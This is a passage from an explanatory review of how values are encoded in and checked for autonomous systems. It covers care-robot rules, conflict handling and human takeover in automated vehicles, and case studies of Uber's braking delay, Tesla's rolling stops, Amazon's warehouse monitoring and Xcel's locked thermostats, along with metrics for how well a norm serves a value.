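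The tests also could not show whether the rules were right, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. In their version of the logic, an exception counts only if every exception listed before it also applies. This has an odd effect on the mealtime rule, which is meant to protect patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

| Patient at risk who is not ready to eat | What the rule requires |
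|---|---|
| Awake | Remind the patient to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) | Wake the patient gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep | Alert a nurse |

Under this reading, the robot alerts a nurse at once only if the patient is in REM sleep. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the last exception that applies takes precedence, so the robot would alert a nurse in all three cases. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately chose the order in the exercise rule so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting a session. They say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems, which is reasonable but leaves some of the most serious cases outside the software that enforces the ethical rules.

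Four experts reviewed the rules and generally found them clear and correct. All four were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, so the review did not include patients or nurses.

Even these experts disagreed about the reason for an exception in a rule on sharing medical data. The robot shares a patient's data on request unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is unauthorised. The researchers had linked this exception to autonomy. Two experts agreed, but another argued that it reflected a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted that view. The robot behaves the same way under both interpretations, but the difference would matter when someone revises the rule, for example because a patient wants to share data with a daughter who is not on the authorised list. The patient's wish is a strong reason to change the list if the exception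 exists to protect autonomy, but if it exists to comply with the law, the centre may only need to check what the law allows.

### When no option is clearly best

SLEEC@run.time assumes that people have already settled the conflicts between the rules. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) considers automated vehicles that face conflicts nobody has settled. It proposes defining in advance which trade-offs a vehicle may make by itself and when it must pass the decision to someone else.

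They define a conflict as a situation in which, given what the vehicle believes, no strategy clearly meets its goals better than the others. For example, two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends may both aim to keep going and avoid a collision, but neither can do both unless they agree on who goes first. Because the definition depends on beliefs, some conflicts are only apparent. If one driver has already decided to wait, a flash of the headlights is enough to end the conflict.

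Rakow and colleagues include values by imagining a second agent whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. For example, a truck's own goal might be to deliver on time, while the imaginary agent's goal is to let a faster truck finish overtaking. A conflict between values then becomes a conflict between two agents' goals, which designers can analyse with existing methods.

However, the vehicle can always ignore the imaginary agent. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often it may do so before it counts as misaligned. They suggest that designers could set a quota, such as putting the environment before driving efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. Such a quota is easy to check but easy to satisfy without doing much good. On a 100 km trip, a car could drive economically for 51 km behind slow traffic, where doing so doesn't slow it down, and waste fuel for the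 other 49.

Rakow and colleagues also use conflicts to find out what people value. Their example is a cyclist who feels intimidated when automated cars pass too closely. The method has five steps:

1. Developers make cautious initial assumptions about the values at stake, such as cyclists' comfort.
2. They build a simple model of how cars and cyclists interact, including each one's goals, beliefs and possible actions.
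3. Software searches the model for conflicts, such as a car that passes at a legal distance but still makes the cyclist uncomfortable.
4. Developers show these situations to cyclists, perhaps as animations, and vary details such as the lighting and the road surface.
5. They use the answers to revise the assumptions and the model, and repeat the search until the model reflects what cyclists expect.

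The cyclists might say they also dislike being splashed or hearing the noise. A concrete scene probably prompts more useful answers than asking people whether they value comfort. The search can find only conflicts the model can represent, so it would miss splashing until a cyclist mentioned it.

Developers could then change the car's beliefs by enabling it to recognise signs of discomfort, its actions by preventing it from passing closely, or its goals by allowing more time for the trip. Complaints after launch can start the same process, provided the car recorded the right information. If it logged only speed and distance, engineers may never learn that the cyclist was upset about a puddle.

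### Deciding when to hand over

Engineers already define the road, weather, speed and other conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate safely, called its operational design domain. Rakow and colleagues extend this to a "value-aligned operational design domain" that also specifies which goals the vehicle may sacrifice, which of them matter more, and when it must hand over the decision.

In one example, a car on a highway may make its own trade-offs between lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic, which the designers have not ranked. It can start doing so only if it is not due to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has agreed to let the trip take up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit, it prompts the driver for a decision. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds,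 it hands over control.

The confidence levels affect people's values as much as the limits do. On a trip that should take an hour, the driver has accepted a delay of up to 12 minutes. The car does not ask the driver even if it is 80% confident that the delay will be longer. A lower confidence threshold would protect the driver's punctuality better but interrupt the driver more often.

The car could also pass a decision to a remote operator, an oversight system or another design domain with different priorities. It would explain the conflict, estimate the latest time an answer could still help, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none came. Rakow and colleagues propose this approach but report no road trials, and they have not yet formally defined conditions such as "normal traffic".

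AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes a harder case. A dog runs in front of an automated car, which can continue and injure the dog, swerve into the path of an oncoming automated car that might make room, or hit the roadside barrier. The summary says the last two options risk only material damage, which seems to understate the danger to anyone in either car. The researchers would let a car defer some decisions to its passenger, but no passenger could make this one in a fraction of a second. The car would carry out its fallback manoeuvre, so whoever chose that manoeuvre would in effect have decided what happens to the dog.

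### Meaningful human control

Requiring a human to be able to intervene does not ensure that the human is in control. The idea of meaningful human control arose in debates about autonomous weapons as a response to this problem. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The operator affects what happens but may know too little to make a real decision. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have little time and tend to accept whatever a machine proposes.

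Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One test is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. A car that brakes for a child on a crosswalk doesn't track the reason for braking if it would have driven over a child in darker clothes. The second condition, tracing, requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person. It draws on a theory of moral responsibility in which people must understand that their decisions affect the world and that others may hold them responsible.

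A system can meet these conditions without anyone operating it directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on how well a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on whether they physically cause each action. A driverless train that stops outside a tunnel because its designers thought carefully about evacuation might therefore be under meaningful human control, while a driver holding the wheel might not be in control of the car if they don't know what the automation is about to do. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as a basis for guidelines on routine driving, where the right action is often unclear.

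The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should prevail. An automated car could track the reasons of drivers, manufacturers or governments, and these may conflict. For example, a driver might want to arrive on time while a regulator wants lower emissions. Meaningful human control is therefore more useful for judging whether a system responds to people's reasons than for resolving conflicts between them.

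### How well people take over

The case for handing over to people depends partly on how quickly they can respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, focusing on cars that let drivers do something else until the car asks them to take over. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

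The average take-over time is a poor guide to how long a car should give drivers to take control, because some take much longer than most. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a car that allows 5 seconds will leave the tenth driver unprepared. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. People responded faster in urgent situations and to alerts that used sound or vibration, and more slowly if they were using a handheld device. *Highly automated driving* (2025) identifies working memory as the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision.

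Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. The studies they compared recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. More time does not always help, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In those studies, the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver has started to act.

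Real cars may give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would respond more than two seconds after either car had left its lane.

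The largest set of evidence from ordinary roads concerns driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, meaning how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

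The results show that the risk often continues to grow after a person takes control, so a system that stops helping at that moment may leave the driver without help when the risk is highest. Wang and Zhou suggest continuing to assess safety while the driver's braking takes effect. The results do not show that the takeovers made the cars less safe. The gap was already closing, braking takes time to work, and many drivers probably took over because they had noticed a danger. The study also can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

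Some failures come without a request for a person to take over. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In some trials, the driver and the automation pushed on the steering wheel at the same time. In others, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied enough force and resumed after the driver relaxed.

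The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also reported less control when the car resisted their steering, and more when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go. The same complaint arises with other systems, such as thermostats that customers could not override. The driving study measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university community, and drove without pedals. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause a collision, so they were probably more alert than ordinary drivers. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

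Trentesaux and Karnouskos doubt that handing control to people in a crisis works well, except perhaps as a temporary solution, because people may react too slowly or misjudge the situation. The evidence on takeovers supports their doubt about emergencies. A driver who gets half a second's warning may still be legally responsible for the crash, but it would be hard to argue that the driver had meaningful control.

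The highway example is more promising. It gives 30 seconds' notice, twice the longest period recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, and a question about arriving late needs no quick reaction. But takeover studies measure how soon people steer or brake, so they provide little evidence about how long someone who has been watching a film needs to understand a conflict between values and make a decision they would later endorse.

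When there is no time to ask people, they can still have control if they decide beforehand, as with the driver's 20% limit on delays. Developers could do the same for the fallback manoeuvre by showing passengers, cyclists and other stakeholders what the car will do if nobody answers, then revising the manoeuvre based on their feedback. This would also make responsibility easier to trace, because the people who approved the manoeuvre would have known what the car would do.

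Care robots often have more time than cars to get help from a person, but that person may be busy. If a robot in a rehabilitation centre alerts a nurse who is helping another patient, the alert protects no one until the nurse arrives. The centre could apply Liang and colleagues' idea by measuring how long night staff take to reach each room and adding a buffer. If a patient with low blood sugar cannot safely wait that long, the robot needs to call earlier or the centre needs another nurse.

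## What deployed systems show

Most of the methods described so far have been tried in workshops, simulations and laboratories. Companies have put machines on roads, in warehouses and in homes with settings that trade one value against another. Outsiders usually learn about these settings only through an accident, a recall or a complaint. The four cases below show who chose a setting and what it did, but because cases become public this way, they don't represent deployed systems in general.

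| System | Setting | What it favoured | What it put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Hold back emergency braking for one second, and don't brake hard if a crash is unavoidable | Smooth driving without false alarms | The safety of people on the road |
| Tesla's driving software, 2020–22 | Roll past some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph | Progress through quiet junctions | Obeying the law, and the safety of people crossing |
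| Amazon's warehouses in France | Flag very fast scans and long pauses, and keep the data for 31 days | Accuracy and output | Workers' privacy and freedom from pressure |
| Xcel Energy's thermostat programme, 2022 | Block customers' overrides in an energy emergency | A reliable electricity supply | Comfort and control at home |

### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the design rules for its brakes.

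Uber set two limits on automatic braking. The car could brake no harder than 7 m/s², roughly three-quarters of what the police calculated it could achieve on that road. The braking could also build up no faster than 5 m/s³, a limit on how abruptly it came on. If avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and did the following:

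1. It held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits could now prevent a collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

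Uber told investigators that it held back the brakes because of false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a hazard that doesn't exist may cause a crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show whether sudden braking caused any of them, but they make Uber's concern about false alarms easier to understand.

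The decision not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable is harder to defend. By then the software had already spent a second checking for a false alarm. The rule also considered only whether the car could avoid a collision. A rule that scored the energy of the impact would have made the car slow down as much as it could.

The car's records show how little time was left when the software recognised the emergency.

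| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle | Made the same two predictions in turn |
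| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle | Recognised the emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had detected her early enough for the car to stop, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, including the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In effect, the designers had turned a norm about where people should cross into a prediction about where they would. Signs beside the road directed people to the crosswalk, but a decorative brick pattern on the central strip looked like a path.

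A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that steady braking of about 2 m/s² from the moment of detection would have stopped the car before it reached her, as would about 4 m/s² from 2.6 seconds away. Both are well within Uber's limit on braking force. At 1.2 seconds, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 mph, but braking that built up only as fast as Uber allowed would have left it over 30 mph. In this situation, the limit on abruptness would have made more difference than the limit on force, even though it looks like a matter of comfort.

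The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that Uber gave up a useful safeguard.

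That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to help. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its cars and rarely checking its videos of the remaining one.

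After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision, and to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. The company also enabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber could have made all of these changes before the crash, although resolving the conflict between the two braking systems probably took some engineering.

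### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent some of its customers a software update that let their cars pass a stop sign without stopping. The function, called "rolling stop", was part of a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form in which Tesla reported the defect to the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for using it:

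- The function was enabled in the car's profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. This is very close to a SLEEC rule, with a default response and a carefully limited exception. The exception also has some merit. Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and a car travelling at 5.6 mph and braking at 7 m/s² stops within half a metre. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function.

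The main weakness is that the exception depends on the car detecting other people. A full stop is most useful when a driver has overlooked someone, because it allows time for a second look. A car that has failed to detect a cyclist will treat the junction as empty and roll through, so the exception removes the protection when it is needed. Words such as "relevant" and "sufficient" also leave important decisions to software that the cyclist knows nothing about.

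Tesla made rolling through stop signs a setting, which left the final choice to the car's owner. This respects the owner's preferences, and would be reasonable for something like seat temperature, but it also gives the owner control over a protection that belongs to everyone at the junction. A stop sign exists partly to protect others from drivers who think it is safe to keep going.

Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and the remedy was another software update, due to begin in early February. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively". The dates suggest that the regulator's questions contributed to the decision, since the function had already been on the road for 15 months.

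In terms of a weighted objective, Tesla had given legality a finite weight, so saving a little time at a quiet junction could outweigh obeying the law. The recall disabled the function and restored strict priority for the stop sign, but the problem continued. In February 2023 the regulator announced a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with the test software because the software "may cause crashes". Fortune (2023) reported that the notice's examples included failing to stop completely and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. The software also did not always follow speed limits.

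The 2022 recall concerned a named function with written conditions. Regulators could discuss those conditions with Tesla, and engineers could turn the function off. The later examples describe only how the cars behaved, so it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether someone chose that behaviour or it resulted from a software error. This is a practical reason to write trade-offs as explicit rules, even when the rules are bad.

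### Amazon's scanner thresholds

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses record items with handheld scanners as they store, pick and pack them. Amazon uses the scans to track stock and orders, and supervisors use them to coach workers or reassign them during a shift. This forms a control loop in which people do much of the physical work. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners. A supervisor could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

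In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly because of three of these indicators. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes them as follows:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
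- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Amazon set a threshold for fast scanning because items scanned very quickly are more likely to end up in the wrong place, and another for long pauses because they may mean that something has gone wrong in the supply chain. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to monitor the handling of goods closely, but concluded that these indicators went too far because workers might have to justify even a very short pause, and Amazon already had many other ways to check quality and safety in real time.

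The CNIL also objected to keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days. It argued that supervisors could help or reassign people using live data and selected totals, such as weekly ones, and that weekly statistics for each worker would be enough for training and appraisals. This is the kind of respecification Van de Poel recommends, because it keeps the purpose of the monitoring and reduces what the system records about each person.

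SecurityWeek reported that Amazon responded by promising to turn off the signal for fast scans and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. The company also appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, confirms that the court partly annulled the CNIL's decision. PPC Land, a trade publication, gives a fuller account of the court's reasons.

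| Setting | The CNIL's view | The Council of State's view |
|---|---|---|
| Flag scans less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful, because it monitors storage work to the nearest second | Lawful, because it identifies possible errors and does not make anyone work at a certain speed |
| Flag pauses of ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers may have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses and does not govern legally required breaks |
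| Flag shorter pauses | Unlawful for the same reason | Lawful, because it covers only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks |
| Keep all the indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive, because Amazon did not show why it needed them for so long |

The CNIL and the court applied the same law to the same thresholds and reached opposite conclusions on three of the four settings. The CNIL concentrated on what the indicators allowed a supervisor to do to a worker, while the court looked at what each indicator was for and when it was triggered. As in the invented factory, they disagreed about what privacy requires, not about whether it matters or whether a warehouse may check for errors.

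The court's approach has a weakness when a system has many indicators. A signal that appears only after ten minutes seems modest by itself, as does one that appears only around breaks, but a worker experiences them together, along with the signal for working too fast and dozens of others. The CNIL took this into account when it set the fine, noting that the monitoring was so extensive and permanent that it kept workers under continuous pressure. But designers can tell more easily from the court's approach which settings are allowed.

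Amazon lost twice on the 31-day retention period. European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need and to be able to prove it. The court found that Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long, and called this serious negligence. The law requires something similar to the traceability that Wohlrab and colleagues recommend, since a company must be able to connect a number in its software to a purpose. If Amazon's engineers had had to write down a reason for each retention period, they might have noticed that a shorter one would do.

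Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data, so some did not know the terms on which it was monitoring them. Amazon did not contest this finding. The dispute over the thresholds was settled six years after the CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019.

### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Xcel Energy, which supplies electricity to about 1.3 million customers in Colorado, pays some of them to let it adjust their thermostats on hot days. Raising the target temperature in thousands of homes reduces air conditioning use and so the load on the grid. Customers received $100 for joining the programme, AC Rewards, and $25 for each year they stayed. They could normally override the company's setting, but not during a declared energy emergency (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers’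 thermostats over ‘energy emergency’*, 2022).

On 30 August 2022, temperatures reached about 90°F (32 °C) and a power plant went offline. Xcel declared an emergency, and 22,000 customers could not change their thermostats for several hours. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one customer said his was locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26 °C). Others reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31 °C). The lock fixed only the target temperature, so a home with weak air conditioning could have become much hotter than that.

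Reports differ on how many people had joined the programme. KNSI (2022) gives roughly 45,600 customers, which would mean the lock affected about half of them, whereas Boston 25 News gives a total of 22,000. Both describe this as Xcel's first use of the lock, and the programme was already six years old.

Xcel's defence was that the programme was voluntary. There is also a good practical argument for the lock. If customers can override the setting whenever they are uncomfortable, many will do so on the hottest afternoons, when the grid most needs the reduction. A power cut would then leave people without any air conditioning, including those who had never joined. Xcel was also more open about its priorities than Uber and Tesla were, since it paid customers who agreed to let it control their thermostats in an emergency.

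That agreement is still a weak proxy for what people wanted on the day. Customers had learned over six summers that they could override the setting, and the one who spoke to Denver7 tried to because it had always worked before. The person who joined also accepted the lock on behalf of everyone else in the home, perhaps including a baby or an elderly parent. The yearly payment was $25 no matter how long the lock lasted, if it was used at all, and whether the home reached 79°F or 88°F.

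Xcel could have used a better rule with the thermostats already installed. They measure indoor temperature, so Xcel could have lifted the lock in any home that became hotter than, say, 84°F. This exception would protect the people most at risk while keeping most of the reduction in demand. Someone would still have to choose the temperature, and Xcel would have to estimate how many homes would exceed it on a very hot day. The company could also have let households with a medical need keep their override.

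High temperatures and a power plant outage again led Xcel to issue an emergency alert in August 2025, urging customers to use less electricity, according to a Colorado General Assembly brief on managing electricity demand. Such alerts leave the choice with customers, but the company cannot know in advance how many will agree.

### Who chose, and who could object

In all four cases, the machine mostly did what its designers had programmed it to do. Uber's software delayed braking for one second, and Xcel's thermostats locked when the company declared an emergency. A company that checked only whether the software followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong with either setting.

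The companies chose the settings, and any choice they offered others went to customers. A Tesla owner could enable rolling stops and an Xcel customer could decline to join the programme, but the woman in Tempe, a cyclist at a stop sign and a temporary worker in a warehouse had no such choice. Value sensitive design would classify the cyclist and the woman in Tempe as indirect stakeholders, and even a short list of such people would have included someone crossing the road. Such a list might not have changed the setting, but it would have given someone a reason to ask what happened to pedestrians during that one second.

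Designers got very different amounts of guidance from the law. A stop sign leaves little room for interpretation, which is probably why Tesla gave up its exception within days of meeting the regulator. Data protection law states a general principle, and a regulator and a court had to work out what it meant for a 1.25-second threshold. For Uber's brakes, there was hardly any guidance. The NTSB noted that there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. It recommended that developers be required to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that Arizona review a plan for managing the risks before issuing a permit.

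Such a review would help only if it covered the settings themselves. Uber could truthfully have told a reviewer that its car detected hazards, could brake automatically and had a trained operator. The danger came from how these parts worked together, and a reviewer would have had to ask what the car did when it needed to brake harder than 7 m/s².

Designers could have raised this question earlier with some of the formal methods. Given Uber's braking rules and the harm "the car hits a person without braking hard", a checker such as LEGOS should find the problem almost immediately. It could also find the conflict between Tesla's exception and a rule that cars must stop at stop signs. It could not have settled the dispute over Amazon's indicators, which was about how much monitoring is too much. It would have revealed that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past locations only if someone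 had included that in the model.

There is little public evidence that companies use these methods in commercial products. The strongest evidence is for rulebooks. nuTonomy's own researchers say its production software used one, but their account doesn't show how the cars behaved in ordinary service. The published tests of SLEEC rules used software models, simulated cases and prototype robots. Value-based engineering has been used in real projects, including UNICEF's Yoma platform, but those products were mostly ordinary software. The settings that caused trouble in these four cases were much simpler: a delay, a speed, a few time limits and a lock.

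## Testing for alignment, and why specifications fall short

When Xcel's thermostats locked, they did what their specification required, but some customers' homes became very hot. This case would have needed both of the checks that engineers distinguish: verification, which tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification is what people wanted. Tzeng and Dignum apply the same distinction to values, using verification to check whether the software incorporates the chosen values correctly and validation to check whether its decisions agree with human values or a society's principles.

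A system can pass the first check and fail the second. In the invented apartment block, a tester might find no daytime thermometer reading below the required 18 °C and pass the controller, while the frail tenant sits by the draughty window at 15 °C. Someone would have to visit the flat to discover this, because the requirement doesn't cover the temperature at the tenant's chair, and more tests against it wouldn't reveal the problem.

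Most of the formal methods are better at checking whether a system follows its rules (verification) than whether the rules are right (validation). The 750 test cases for the rehabilitation robot compared its behaviour with its own rules. The model checker that found that ALMI was a minute late also took the rules as given, whereas the case of the unconscious person on the floor exposed a fault in the rules. Software such as LEGOS helps with validation, but only for harms that someone has already described. Tzeng and Dignum still list what "correct" alignment would look like as an open question, so testers have no standard for deciding whether a system passes.

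### A score for how well a norm serves a value

One response is to define alignment as a number. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, treat a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. Whenever the world moves from one state to another, a person can rate the change with respect to a value, from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better). A norm alters which changes can happen or where they lead. Its alignment with the value is the average rating along the paths that the norm allows:

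alignment = sum of the ratings for every step on every path ÷ total number of steps

In the simplest case, each state has a score and the rating is the change in that score. Suppose the apartment block adopts the norm that the boiler serves the coldest flat first. The designers score fairness as 1 minus a tenth of the gap, in degrees, between the warmest and coldest flats. One morning the gap shrinks from 6 degrees to 5 and then to 3, so the score goes from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.7. The changes, 0.1 and 0.2, average 0.15. The norm serves the value if the average is positive and works against it if the average is negative.

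A real system has too many paths to check each one, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample. They demonstrate the measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The norms are three ways of taxing the winnings, and the software plays a ten-round game 20,000 times. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles out this proposal because researchers often assign numbers to how far a norm promotes a value but typically neglect the mathematics behind those numbers.

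When ratings are changes in a score, the scores between the start and end of a path cancel out of the average. If the fairness score went from 0.4 to 0 and then to 0.7, the average would still be 0.15, although the gap between flats reached 10 degrees on the way. A block that stays at 0.9 all winter gets an average of 0, which is worse than that of the block that improved from 0.4 to 0.7. Sierra and colleagues define a way to compare a norm with an alternative, which helps here. They also acknowledge that their formula treats every path as equally likely, so a rare boiler failure counts as much as an ordinary morning.

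The larger problem is that the scores depend on what fairness means. The calculation above assumed equal temperatures, but the tenants might mean equal bills. The corner flat loses heat quickly, so warming it makes the bills more unequal. Under that definition, the same boiler behaviour might take the score from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.5, and the norm's alignment would be −0.15.

Sierra and colleagues found a similar reversal in their game. They wrote four definitions of how a person might regard equality, ranging from preferring equal winnings to preferring one's own winnings regardless of equality. Under the first definition, a tax that took a larger share of larger winnings did best in four of the five combinations of strategies they tried. Under the last definition, the same tax did worst when the person always cooperated and the opponent played at random. The researchers leave to future work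 how such preferences should follow from facts about the world. Until that is explained, a tester can verify the arithmetic but has to ask people in order to validate the scores.

### Tying values to contexts and measurements

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, fill in part of what is missing. They represent a value as a branching diagram with an abstract idea such as fairness at the top, narrower meanings such as reciprocity below it, and properties that software can check at the bottom. Each item has a number for its importance, and the importance of a general item is the average of the items directly below it. Alignment then depends on the properties:

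alignment = sum of (importance × degree of satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

In their example, a property with an importance of 1 is 50% satisfied, and another with an importance of 0.5 is 90% satisfied. The result is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2, or 0.475.

The same diagram can serve different contexts because each community sets its own importance numbers. The main use case is uHelp, a phone app through which people ask their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. A group of single parents in Barcelona thought fairness meant a balance between giving and receiving help. That definition didn't suit a community of volunteers who support older people, since the older people mostly ask for help and should feel free to do so. For this community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers, so Osman and d'Inverno give the even division of work an importance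 of 0.9 and the balance between giving and receiving 0. They have also worked with firefighters and report that those in Costa Rica held categorically different values from those in Catalonia.

The uHelp example accidentally shows why validation matters. The single parents' norm is that members should not ask for more help than they offer. But the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio. If the designers set the maximum ratio at 10, a member who makes ten requests for every offer scores 1, and a member who makes two offers for every request scores −0.5. This is probably an error in the paper, and there is no sign that the app rewards greedy members. But if a programmer implemented the formula exactly, a tester who compared the code with the formula would approve it. Anyone who compared the formula with the norm could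 catch the mistake.

The definitions took a lot of work in a third use case, at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues tried to define four principles of medical ethics. After several months of discussion with three doctors, they had equations for benefiting the patient and for avoiding harm, both based on changes in the patient's condition, such as in pain and independence. They planned to give questionnaires to a larger group of doctors and nurses to find out how to combine these changes. For autonomy, they identified three norms, including one against pressing a patient to accept or reject a treatment, but staff would have to judge whether anyone had broken them. They had not yet found any clear norms for justice.

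Yet Osman and d'Inverno report that all three doctors consulted at the hospital considered justice the most important of the four. Software that optimised only what it could score would leave justice out.

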